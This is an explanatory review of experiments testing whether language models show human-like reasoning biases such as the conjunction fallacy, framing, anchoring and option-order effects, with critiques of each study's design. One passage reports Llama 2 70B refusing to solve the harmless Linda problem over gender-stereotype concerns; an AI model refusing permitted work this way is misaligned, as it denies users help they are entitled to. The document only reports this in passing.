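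GPT-4's success is harder to interpret. It usually reasoned in writing before answering, but it still got 88 percent right when told to give only the shortest possible answer. Hagendorff and colleagues think ChatGPT's training probably included many similar puzzles. They showed how quickly such exposure can help by putting solved examples in davinci-003's prompt. Two examples raised its accuracy on one type of puzzle from 2 to 92 percent, and 30 examples raised its accuracy on the bat-and-ball type from 0 to 78 percent. Exposure to similar puzzles is a less convincing explanation for the results on questions with false assumptions, where GPT-4 got 88 percent right and davinci-003 got 18 percent, because those questions have no common pattern.

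### Seven models, twelve problems, ten runs

In their ten-run experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi used models from four companies, all available in 2023, with the default settings. They graded both the answer and the explanation. They counted a right answer as human-like only if the reasoning was sound, and a wrong answer only if it was the known human error. They put all other wrong answers in a separate group, including those where the model reasoned correctly but stated the wrong conclusion. The figures below are percentages of each model's 120 responses.

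| | Right, sound reasoning | Right, faulty reasoning | Wrong, human error | Wrong, other | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2 | 4.2 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 11.7 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Bard (Google) | 35.8 | 23.3 | 8.3 | 32.5 | 0 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 55.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 21.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 2.5 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 60.8 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.0 | 19.2 | 3.3 | 70.0 | 2.5 |
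| Llama 2 70B | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.7 |

All seven models made fewer human-like errors than other errors. In half of Claude 2's other errors, the reasoning was right but the final answer was wrong. Without those, its human-like errors would slightly outnumber the rest.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that these models do not fail in the way people do, which is true on average but less uniformly so on single problems. All ten of Bard's human-like errors came from the original card task, where it made the same mistake on every run. GPT-4 made only five human-like errors, all on the card task or an easier version of it. On the Linda problem, at least six of GPT-3.5's ten answers and seven of Claude 2's were human-like errors. A model can therefore consistently make a human-like error on one problem even if most of its errors elsewhere are of another kind, and the average depends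 on which twelve problems the experimenters chose.

The choice of problems also affects how many non-human-like errors are possible, because several problems require a calculation and any arithmetic mistake counts as such an error. All seven models did worse on those problems than on the rest. People make arithmetic mistakes too, but Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi took the human answers from earlier literature, which concentrates on the typical error, so it is unclear how often people would have given other wrong answers to the same twelve problems.

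Written reasoning may explain part of the difference from the earlier results. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra, its tempting errors fell from 80 to 29 percent, but its other errors rose from 15 to 43 percent because it made mistakes in the working. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested chatbots that usually explained their answers, which would also make their errors less like human ones.

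The twelve problems include the card task, the Linda problem and several probability puzzles, and each has a right answer. None resembles the Allais paradox, so the results are about reasoning and can't settle whether a model's preferences between gambles are consistent.

### Whether varied answers are irrational

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call the models' inconsistency between runs an additional layer of irrationality and a clear difference from people. However, the human experiments usually asked each person once, so nobody knows how many of Tversky and Kahneman's students would have answered the Linda problem differently the next day. Ten runs of a model give a spread of answers, as ten students would, but this does not show that the model is less consistent than a single student. The Zurich experiment found that people who face the same choice between gambles repeatedly also change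 their answers.

A fair comparison would require asking one person the same question ten times without them remembering their earlier answers. An experimenter can do this with gambles by hiding them among dozens of similar ones, but can hardly do it with the Linda problem.

When a problem has one right answer, variation across runs is not a separate failing from the errors themselves. A model that is right in six runs out of ten necessarily varies, but it is more rational than a perfectly consistent model that makes the same mistake in all ten. The variation is evidence about the cause of the errors, because a model that makes an error in only four runs out of ten isn't following a fixed rule that always produces that error.

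The amount of variation also depends on the temperature, which Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi left at the default because most users do. Using the default is a good way to find out what users will see, but the variation then partly reflects a setting that the provider chose. Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, also used the default settings. They report that models such as GPT-4 gave different answers to identical prompts, but not how often.

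Some researchers object to giving language models tests designed for people, and argue that comparisons between people and machines should be "species-fair". They worry that a model can fail such a test for superficial reasons, in which case the failure reveals little about its abilities. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi reply that language models are meant to produce human-like language, so tests for humans are appropriate.

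Their reply is convincing for studies of whether a model's answers resemble people's, because that comparison requires giving both the same problem. It is less convincing for studies of whether the model can reason. Llama 2 70B, for example, declined to solve the Linda problem, citing its gender stereotypes. The refusal probably resulted from safety training, and it doesn't show whether the model could apply the conjunction rule.

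### How memory can mislead

A typical web page about the Linda problem gives the question, the answer most people choose and an explanation of why that answer is wrong. A model that has learned this material may answer correctly without being able to apply the rule to an unfamiliar problem, so it looks more rational than it is. Or it may repeat the popular wrong answer, because that answer so often follows the question in the training text. It then seems to have a human-like bias that it would not show on unfamiliar problems.

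Rewriting the problem can help separate these possibilities. An experimenter can keep the logic and change the story, or keep most of the story and change the logic. The table gives the expected answers in the clearest cases.

| What produces the answer | Original problem | New story, same logic | Same story, new logic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory of the solution | right | unreliable | the old solution, now wrong |
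| Memory of the human error | human error | unreliable | the old error |
| Human-like bias | human error | human error | whatever is now tempting |
| The correct rule | right | right | right |

GPT-3's answer to the garbled bat question could be a remembered error, although a person might also answer 10 cents after assuming a typing mistake. Giving a problem a new story does not always test understanding, because a model can learn a pattern that works across many stories. A model that has learned to pick the shorter option will solve the Linda problem in any new story without understanding it. Changing "and" to "or" would reveal this shortcut, because the longer option, "a bank teller or active in the feminist movement", is at least as probable as "a bank teller".

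Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi checked whether the models named each problem, as a sign that they had memorized it. Bard named the Linda problem in all ten runs and solved it every time. The only other problem that any model named was the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. But a model can memorize a problem without naming it. Claude 2 never named the Monty Hall problem and GPT-3.5 named the original version in only four runs, yet both gave the right answer all ten times.

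The experiment also included easier versions of three problems, which people solve more often. Models that reason as people do should also do better on them. The models other than Llama improved on a probability problem about AIDS but not on the card task, where GPT-4 fell from nine right answers in ten runs to six, and Claude 2 from six to four. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that the models had seen the classic versions in training. That is plausible, but with only ten runs of each version, differences this small could easily be chance.

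### Replacing Linda

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran much larger rewriting experiments in *A Peek into Token Bias*. They generated hundreds of new problems like Linda's from everyday stories, news reports, disease symptoms and celebrity names. They then changed one element of each problem and compared each model's answers to the two versions. If the change makes no difference, a model should solve only the first version about as often as it solves only the second. They call a reliable imbalance *token bias* and take it as evidence that the model relies on superficial patterns instead of reasoning.

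One experiment replaced the extra detail in the longer option with an irrelevant one. In one problem, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about his cultural heritage, and the question is whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker or a law enforcement worker who takes part in cultural preservation organizations. In the changed version, the second option is a law enforcement worker who learns to play the ukulele. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved 360 of the 400 problems only in the changed version and 5 only in the original, so it failed at least 90 percent of the originals.

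Tversky and Kahneman attributed the conjunction fallacy to people judging probability by resemblance, so an added detail is persuasive when it fits the description. An irrelevant detail should therefore make the fallacy less common in people, as it did in GPT-4o. The result shows that GPT-4o did not apply the conjunction rule reliably, but "token bias" and "human-like bias" predict the same answers here. When the prompt included three solved examples, GPT-4o solved almost every problem.

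The best-known experiment replaced Linda with a character called Bob in a solved example before the question, and left the question itself unchanged. Most models did worse on the 500 test problems after the switch.

| Model | Right only after the Linda example | Right only after the Bob example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 110 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 18 |
| Llama 3 70B | 253 | 18 |
| Mistral Large | 286 | 18 |

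Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the name "Linda", which models have often seen next to the right answer, but the Bob example they print differs in more than the name. Bob is an environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company, and the longer option comes first, so the right answer is the second option instead of the first, as it is in the Linda example. The instructions for generating 400 of the 500 test problems also put the right answer first. A model that copied the answer's position from the example would therefore do well after the Linda example and badly after the Bob example, even if it ignored the names. Ruling this out would require a version that changes only the name.

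Two other changes are easier to interpret. Replacing a celebrity with an unknown person, such as Taylor Swift with Lauren, made the models more accurate, though the improvement was statistically reliable in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompting method. Telling a model that the question was a "Linda Problem" about the conjunction fallacy had a much larger effect. With that hint, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 386 answers and got 8 wrong that it had answered correctly without it. The model evidently could apply the rule, but often did so only when the prompt named the fallacy. A model that recognizes the original problem has in effect received the same hint, so recall can make it appear rational.

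However, the conclusion that these models are not "genuine reasoners" is too strong. The test assumes that a reasoner would make errors equally often on both versions, but people do not meet that standard either. Adding "whether or not" to the first Linda option made people commit the fallacy less often, though it did not change the logic.

### Replacing the suggestive words

In *Meaningless is better*, Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024) removed almost all the content from a less familiar version of the Linda problem. In the problem, a woman with long hair and a colorful coat sits reading in the corner of a café, and the question is whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. They replaced the suggestive words with codes, so the options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who likes to 4l5i". One coded version added neutral descriptions of what the codes stood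 for, such as "a type of occupation". As a control, they also added the descriptions to the original words. The table shows how often each model chose the shorter option, which is the right answer.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini (Google) | Llama 2 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original words | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Original words with descriptions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
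| Codes with descriptions | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Codes without descriptions | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Together, the models improved from no right answers in 80 runs to 13 or 14 in 40. The control rules out the added descriptions as the cause. Chadimová and colleagues conclude that the codes remove the associations that mislead models. The same method helped when they presented the woman's details as a table. In that version, five models gave 11 right answers in 50 runs without codes and 32 with codes but no added explanation.

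But the totals obscure opposite results for GPT-4 and Gemini. GPT-4 solved the coded problem every time with the descriptions and almost never without them, while Gemini solved it only without them. Each model answered each coded prompt almost the same way every time. Even so, ten identical answers to one wording are weak evidence that a model grasps the conjunction rule or is biased against it, because an experimenter who had rerun only one version could have concluded either.

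Stereotypes also can't easily explain the wrong answers to the coded versions, since "4l5i" doesn't resemble anything. Gemini's explanation for one of its choices was that the extra code suggested a more specific detail and was therefore more likely. Llama 2 chose the longer option in all 50 of its runs. That option always came second, so the model may have favored longer options or the last one, and either habit would produce the same answers as the conjunction fallacy. Even the original wording is a weak test of resemblance. A woman reading in a café very probably likes to read, so the two options are almost equally likely, and choosing the wrong one is a much smaller mistake than in the Linda problem.

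Newer models do better on some of these problems. Chadimová and colleagues also gave the original café wording to two reasoning models from early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini solved it in 6 of 10 runs, and Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking solved it in all 10. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with people in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models were more accurate than people on the card task in every condition except one, in which ChatGPT made the human error in Russian. But on questions about word frequency, the models often showed the human tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Memory could explain much of the success on the card task, because the task is famous. ChatGPT's error in Russian fits this explanation, since a model that applied the rule should be able to do so in Russian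 too, while a remembered solution may depend on the language in which the model learned it.

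## Controlled experiments on framing and anchoring

A wrong answer to a single question could come from a bias, a random error or a memorized answer. A controlled experiment narrows down the cause by giving a model two versions of a problem that differ only in the frame or the anchor, and measuring how far its answers move. Noise can still produce a gap between the versions. A model that chooses at random in 20 runs of each will show a gap of at least 20 percentage points about a quarter of the time. But noise is equally likely to move the gap in either direction, so it should average out over many models and problems. A fixed habit, such as always choosing option A, affects both versions equally, so it can't create a gap, though it can hide one.

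Wording sensitivity is harder to rule out, because any two versions of a problem differ in more than their frame. Many reports of human-like biases also establish only that the answers shift, which is not enough to show that the bias is human-like. In the disease problem, the share of people taking the sure option fell from 72 to 22 percent between the two frames. A model whose share fell from 60 to 50 percent would shift in the same direction but only a fifth as far, and one whose share rose from 50 to 60 percent would shift in the opposite direction.

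### One vote in two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models from 11 families a voting dilemma. In the first wording, every living human must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive, and those who choose B die if less than 50 percent of people choose B. In the second wording, those who choose B die if more than 50 percent choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50 percent choose B. Each model answered each wording 20 times with a single letter. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of runs with the first wording and 68.8 percent with the second.

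| Family | Models | Chose B, first wording | Chose B, second wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85.0% |
| Doubao | 4 | 0% | 83.8% |
| Kimi | 3 | 0% | 80.0% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen | 15 | 4.7% | 70.7% |
| Grok | 3 | 3.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT | 18 | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| GLM | 8 | 4.4% | 46.3% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25.0% | 35.0% |

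The share rose in every family, although DeepSeek's increase could be due to chance. Overall, the share moved by 64.5 points, which random error can't explain, because error rates below 50 percent can move it by at most 50 points. Refusals and other unusable answers made up 6 percent of responses to the first wording and 10 percent to the second, too few to matter much.

Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent, but this depends on their assumption that everyone survives if exactly 50 percent choose B. The first wording implies that outcome, because choosing B is fatal only below 50 percent, but the second gives no outcome for a tie. A tie is so unlikely among eight billion voters that this gap can hardly have affected the answers. It probably matters more that readers have to infer from the first wording that B is safe once half the voters choose it, and from the second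 that A is always safe.

Another reason not to treat the shift as irrational is that the outcome here depends on the other voters, whereas in the disease problem it depends only on the chooser. If the other voters read the same text, its wording is evidence about how they will vote. The second wording makes B sound like the common choice, and B is safe if most people choose it. Among these models, B would have lost the vote under the first wording and won under the second. A chooser who cares about other people's survival could therefore switch without contradiction, while a purely selfish one should choose A both times.

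The size of the shift also depends on the temperature, which was 0.1. Suppose the model's score for "A" is 0.3 higher than its score for "B" under the first wording, and 0.3 lower under the second. At temperature 1, the share choosing B would rise from 43 to 57 percent. At 0.1, it would rise from 5 to 95 percent. A small change in the scores can therefore reverse the choice almost completely. At this temperature, 20 runs may also provide little more information than one.

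A was the safe choice under both wordings, so a preference for the letter "A" would lower B's share in both and can't explain the shift. The order of the sentences might contribute, however, because the last outcome in the first wording is death for those who chose B, while in the second it is survival for everyone after a majority chooses B. With only one pair of wordings, the experiment can't show whether the models respond to an appeal to cooperation or to some other feature of the texts. It also had no human participants, so it provides no evidence that the shift is human-like, although Wang and Zhang describe it that way.

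The shift was smaller in responses with visible reasoning, where B's share rose from 0.3 to 25 percent, than in the rest, where it rose from 5 to 81 percent. The two groups may contain different models, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference.

### Risk attitudes that depend on the story

Kahneman and Tversky found that people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested this on five models: GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. It used new scenarios, each with a gain version and a loss version. Every scenario offered a choice of a guaranteed 0.5 points, a 50 percent chance of 1 point, or a 25 percent chance of 2 points, so each option was worth 0.5 points on average. In the loss versions, the points represented losses prevented or ground recovered. Each model answered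 each version 25 times.

| Scenario | Took the certain option, gains | Took the certain option, losses | Shift toward risk under losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | 81 points |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | 42 points |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | 30 points |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | 15 points |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −3 points |
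| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | −6 points |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | −46 points |

All five models shifted in the human direction in the championship scenario and in the opposite direction in the career scenario. Such agreement is very unlikely to be noise. The results also show that the models were not simply following a rule to gamble when losing, which they could have learned from descriptions of the original experiments. Payne concludes that the language of a scenario conveys an attitude to risk, which models learn along with the language.

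However, the two versions of a scenario often describe different facts. The championship game is tied in the gain version, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. For a coach who cares about winning rather than average points, it is sensible to play safe in the first case and gamble in the second, because half a point could decide a tied game but is useless to a team that far behind. In the career scenario, the loss version describes widespread layoffs, which are a good reason to take a guaranteed job. The versions of the border dispute are more alike, but one is about recovering a country's own territory and the other about expanding it. The experiment shows that the models' risk attitudes depend on the story, but not that the models contradict themselves about the same choice.

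The French translation helps check whether the framing effect depends on wording. All the models except Gemini still took more risks when the options were framed as losses, and Gemini took slightly fewer. But the overall shift toward risk fell from 42 to 15 points.

Payne then removed the story and presented the options to GPT-4o and o3 in mathematical notation, with a starting point either at or below a reference level. The models answered that they were indifferent in 396 of 400 runs, and the frame made no difference. Payne takes this as evidence that the bias lies in the language. But the prompt defined the value of a change as V(Δ) = Δ and asked for the action with the highest expected value. This makes the chooser risk-neutral and weights gains and losses equally, so indifference was the correct answer to a math problem rather than a preference.

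In another version, the models had to pick one option, and they took the certain amount in all 399 usable answers, again regardless of the frame. This could reflect caution or the order of the options, since the certain amount came first in the list. A better test would describe plain gambles over money, leave out the value function and vary the order.

### Anchors and the probabilities of answers

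With an anchor, the human direction is easier to define: a higher number should produce a higher estimate. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, tested this without sampling any answers. The prompts imitated the wheel-of-fortune experiment with new questions, such as the percentage of Asian countries in the United Nations. For every answer from 0% to 100%, the experiment recorded the probability that the model assigned to it, rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the average estimate:

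E = 0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + … + 100·p₁₀₀

The anchoring effect is the average estimate with the high anchor minus the average estimate with the low one. Six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, answered five questions, each with two pairs of anchors 55 points apart. The higher anchor raised the average estimate in 58 of the 60 comparisons. Because sampling noise does not affect this result and the direction held across questions and anchors, it is good evidence of a systematic bias in the same direction as in humans, at least in models of this kind.

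The size of the anchoring effect is less clear. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median shift across models was 7.17 points, compared with 20 points between the median estimates in the original human experiment. Valencia-Clavijo cautions against comparing these figures directly, because the human figure comes from one question and the model figure from five others. The models also answered the original question about African countries, but the model median excludes it because it may have been in their training data. On that question, the shift ranged from 4.9 points in GPT-2 to 62.8 in Llama 2.

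An average also doesn't show how the anchor works. Suppose a model estimates 40 percent without an anchor. When given an anchor, it repeats the anchor in a fifth of its answers and still says 40 percent in the rest. Its average estimate is then 34 with an anchor of 10 and 45 with an anchor of 65. The 11-point shift looks like a modest human adjustment, although no single estimate moved partway toward the anchor. Llama 2 may have copied the anchor more often, since its average estimates with an anchor of 65 were between 61.5 and 65.8 on all five new questions. The full set of answer probabilities could distinguish copying from adjustment.

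Valencia-Clavijo also estimated the anchor's contribution by removing parts of the prompt in every combination, a method called Banzhaf attribution. These contributions often disagreed with the shifts in the models' estimates. In GPT-Neo, for example, a higher anchor usually raised the estimates but lowered the anchor's measured contribution. This can happen because the measure gives all 101 answers equal weight, so it reflects whether the anchor makes percentages in general more probable, not whether it favors the high ones.

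### Benchmarks and what their scores measure

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, extended the paired design to 30 biases and 20 models. They wrote two templates for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in the details from 200 management scenarios to make 30,000 tests. The models answered at temperature zero, with the options reversed in half of the tests. The usual score is

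m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the answers to the two versions on a numerical scale, and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means the expected human bias. Answers of 6 and 4, for example, give a score of 0.33 if k is 1.

The average score was 0.41 for framing and 0.39 for anchoring, while a program that chose at random scored about zero on both. Anchoring was positive in 19 of the 20 models. Most other biases also went in the human direction, but two were strongly reversed on average, including status quo bias, where the models tended to favor change. These results are strong evidence that the shifts are systematic. In the anchoring test, though, a model could reasonably take the anchor as a hint. The test asks a manager whether they intend to allocate more than, say, 87 percent of a budget, and then how much they will allocate, without indicating that the 87 is random.

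The scores are little help in judging whether the models' biases are as large as people's, because no people took the tests. They also depend on where the answers fall on the scale, since a two-point difference scores 0.33 for answers of 6 and 4 but 0.67 for answers of 3 and 1.

Malberg and colleagues rank the models by their average absolute score. On this measure the random program scored 0.54, while the models scored between 0.32 and 0.41. If two answers are equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale that starts at zero, the smaller is on average half the larger, so the absolute score averages about 0.5. A model with a low score may therefore be less biased or less erratic.

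This problem affects *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026), which studied what happens when a conversation comes before the question. It tested eight models for nine of the same biases under three conditions: no earlier message, a neutral user message, and a user message that showed a bias. Three models checked the 24,300 biased messages, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also among the eight tested. Compared with no message, the biased message raised the unsigned score in six of the eight models, by 0.022 to 0.051.

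Most of the increase came from having any message at all. A neutral message raised the score in seven models, by up to 0.086, and lowered it by 0.101 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing the neutral message with a biased one usually reduced the score slightly. A user's bias was no more likely to increase the same bias in the model than to increase a different one.

Weerasekara and colleagues interpret the increases as stronger bias, but more erratic answers would also raise the scores, because the averages ranged from 0.29 to 0.49 and random answers would score about 0.5. The paper also describes a second scoring method, which counts three options as 0, 0.5 and 1, but it has the same problem because random choice would again average 0.5.

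Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature zero. As the paper acknowledges, such an answer is a poor summary when several options are almost equally probable. An extra message could then change the answer in either direction, and an unsigned score would count both changes as bias. Repeated runs at a higher temperature, scored with their signs, would help distinguish this noise from a real change in bias. Anchoring hardly responded to the content of the messages, but the planning fallacy, a tendency to underestimate how long things take, increased consistently in all eight models, which is harder to attribute to noise.

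Some newer benchmarks count biased answers instead of measuring a shift. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight biases and classed between 17.8 and 57.3 percent as biased, depending on the model. On framing, OpenAI's o4-mini avoided the biased answer 94 percent of the time and Google's Gemma 2 9B 16 percent. One framing question offers a choice between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and another with an 83 percent success rate. Choosing the second counts as framing bias, but a model could also choose that surgeon because it failed to convert 11 percent mortality into 89 percent success, or because it favors the last option.

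The standard of rationality is also doubtful in places. Knipper and colleagues describe a choice between a certain 100 coins and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of winning 200 and a 20 percent chance of losing 50. They count choosing the certain amount as biased because the gamble is worth 150 coins on average, but expected utility theory allows a cautious person to refuse the gamble. *CogBias* avoids part of this difficulty by using only tasks with a computable right answer and comparing a version of each task that contains a bias trigger with one that doesn't. This design can reveal errors and show whether the trigger caused them, but it can't cover preferences that have no right answer.

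### The same questions for people and models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models with experiments originally designed to document human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but advanced large models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. The preference result suggests that the human-like answers are not just mistakes that disappear as models improve. The two results may differ because beliefs can be checked against a right answer, while models learn preferences mainly from human examples. Instructing the models to decide rationally reduced the biases, so some models can answer more rationally than they do by default.

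*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares the size of biases in people and models by using the same questions for both. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports results for GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction over action, than people did. Whether this preference is an error depends on one's moral theory, since some theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

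In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same omission bias. Unlike the human participants, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", even when rephrasing the question made "no" mean the opposite decision. A model that answers "no" to both "Do you report your colleague?" and "Do you stay silent?" contradicts itself under any moral theory. The tendency to answer "no" is an artifact of the question format, and an experimenter who had used only the first question would have mistaken it for a preference for inaction.

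## Option order, labels and answer format

A model's tendency to pick the first option on a list, or the option labeled "A", can be mistaken for a preference, as can a tendency to answer "no". These tendencies are unrelated to risk or probability, but they can produce answers that resemble several of the classic biases.

### How list order can imitate a framing effect

Suppose a model chooses between a sure option and a gamble, as in the disease problem. Regardless of the frame, it picks the sure option in 90 percent of runs when that option is listed first and in 30 percent when it is listed second. If the experimenter lists the sure option first in the gain version and second in the loss version, its share falls by 60 points between versions. This is a bigger drop than the 50 points Tversky and Kahneman found in people, but it comes entirely from the order of the options. With the opposite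 arrangement, the same model would appear to show a 60-point framing effect in the other direction.

The Allais questions are just as vulnerable to order effects. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If question 1 starts with the certain $1 million and question 2 starts with the 10% chance of $5 million, the model commits the usual violation in every run. Swapping the options in both questions produces the reverse violation. If the more cautious option comes first in both questions, the model seems to follow expected utility.

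Counterbalancing removes the false framing effect. If the experimenter runs each frame in both orders equally often, the model takes the sure option in 60 percent of runs in both frames. Each order needs exactly the same number of runs. If the order is instead randomized for each of 20 runs per frame, the sure option might come first 13 times in one frame and 7 times in the other. The expected shares would then be 69 and 51 percent, and the shuffling alone would cause the 18-point gap.

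The average of 60 percent does not show how much of the choice comes from the content of the options and how much from their position. One way to separate the two is to convert each share p to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A share of 90 percent becomes 2.20, and 30 percent becomes −0.85. If content and position simply add up on this scale, then

content + position = 2.20

content − position = −0.85

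so the content part is 0.68 and the position part is 1.52. This model cares more than twice as much about which option comes first as about which one is safe. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use the same calculation to remove position effects from the choices of twelve models between investment portfolios.

A content part of 0.68 on its own corresponds to a share of 66 percent, so the average of 60 percent slightly understates the model's preference for the sure option. The error grows with the position effect. If the content part is 2 and the position part is 4, the average share is 56 percent, compared with 88 percent without the position effect. Even a counterbalanced experiment can therefore produce a false framing effect if one frame happens to weaken the position preference. This could easily happen, because *Bouba Beats Kiki, and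 Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that the preference for the first item depends on the wording of the prompt. Comparing log-odds avoids this error if the content and position parts are additive. But log-odds are infinite if a model gives the same answer in every run, which is common in small experiments.

Some recent experiments on risk are only partly counterbalanced. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimates how strongly models dislike losses. In most of its conditions, the gamble was option A in about half of the trials. In one condition, though, 1 always meant buying a stock and 0 meant not buying it, so a habit of answering 1 would look like a taste for risk.

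### Position or label

In most experiments, option A comes first and option B second. Swapping the contents of the two options balances position and label together, but it can't show whether the model responds to position or to label. To separate the two, the experimenter also has to include lists with B before A.

| List | A model that picks the first option | A model that picks "A" |
| --- | --- | --- |
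| A. Sure amount, B. Gamble | sure amount | sure amount |
| A. Gamble, B. Sure amount | gamble | gamble |
| B. Sure amount, A. Gamble | sure amount | gamble |
| B. Gamble, A. Sure amount | gamble | sure amount |

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models, all now long out of date, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. All the models favored "A", the smaller ones most strongly. When the researchers averaged over every order of the answers, models without any training to follow instructions gave nearly equal probability to all answers, whatever the question, so their apparent opinions had come mostly from the format. Models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to equal probabilities than to the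 census responses.

In a follow-up with some of the same model families, the researchers varied position and label separately. Both affected the answers, but label effects were more common and declined less with model size. The researchers suspected that the models favored "A" because so many English sentences start with it. To test this, they replaced the label "B" with "I", which starts even more sentences, and the small models switched their preference from "A" to "I".

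Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also concluded in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* that labels matter more than position. They tested 20 models on exam-style questions and measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 on the MMLU benchmark, the standard deviation was 5.5 points. It fell only to 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that "B" could come first, but to 1.0 when they removed the letters. If the model had mainly been following position, shuffling the letters should have made a larger difference and removing them a smaller one.

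Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, disagree because they repeated the shuffling test on eleven models and the results varied too much between models to rule out a position effect. Removing the letters also meant that GPT-3.5 had to write out the whole option, so the drop to 1.0 could come from this change in answer format rather than from the missing letters. Zheng and colleagues themselves found that several models still showed a pronounced position effect without letters.

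More recent evidence points to position, at least for long lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models favored early options more as the list grew longer. Numbering the options in reverse did not change this, so the models were not just choosing low numbers.

There may be no general answer to whether label or position effects dominate. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used labels such as R, S and N, which are about equally common in English, label effects became somewhat rarer but position effects became much stronger. A model with no strong reason to choose an option may follow whichever cue is available. An experimenter who only wants to measure a framing effect does not need to settle the dispute, as long as each option appears in every position and under every label. Moving the sure option up and down the list while always calling it "A" does not control for label effects.

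### When order matters in current models

On questions with a right answer, option order matters less as models improve. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested 41 openly available models on 12 benchmarks and counted the questions on which a model's choice changed with the order. More accurate models had fewer such questions (rank correlation −0.95). In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of law-school admission questions changed the results of leading models on at most 6.2 percent of questions, compared with 25 to 30 percent for small models.

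Models may still have position preferences. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023), by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, found large order effects in GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model, and suggested that order matters when a model is uncertain between its top choices. Later results support this suggestion. Ok and colleagues found that answers changed mainly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) reports that order mostly affects a model's choice among the few options it already ranks highest.

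In log-odds terms, a position part of 1.52 moves the choice share by 64 points if the model is otherwise indifferent between two options, but by only 3 points if the content part is 5.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a test in which models saw only the four possible answers to each question in a legal benchmark, without the question itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, picked the last answer 45 percent of the time and the first 7.7 percent of the time. As a result, its accuracy was 12 percent when the right answer came first and 65 percent when it came last.

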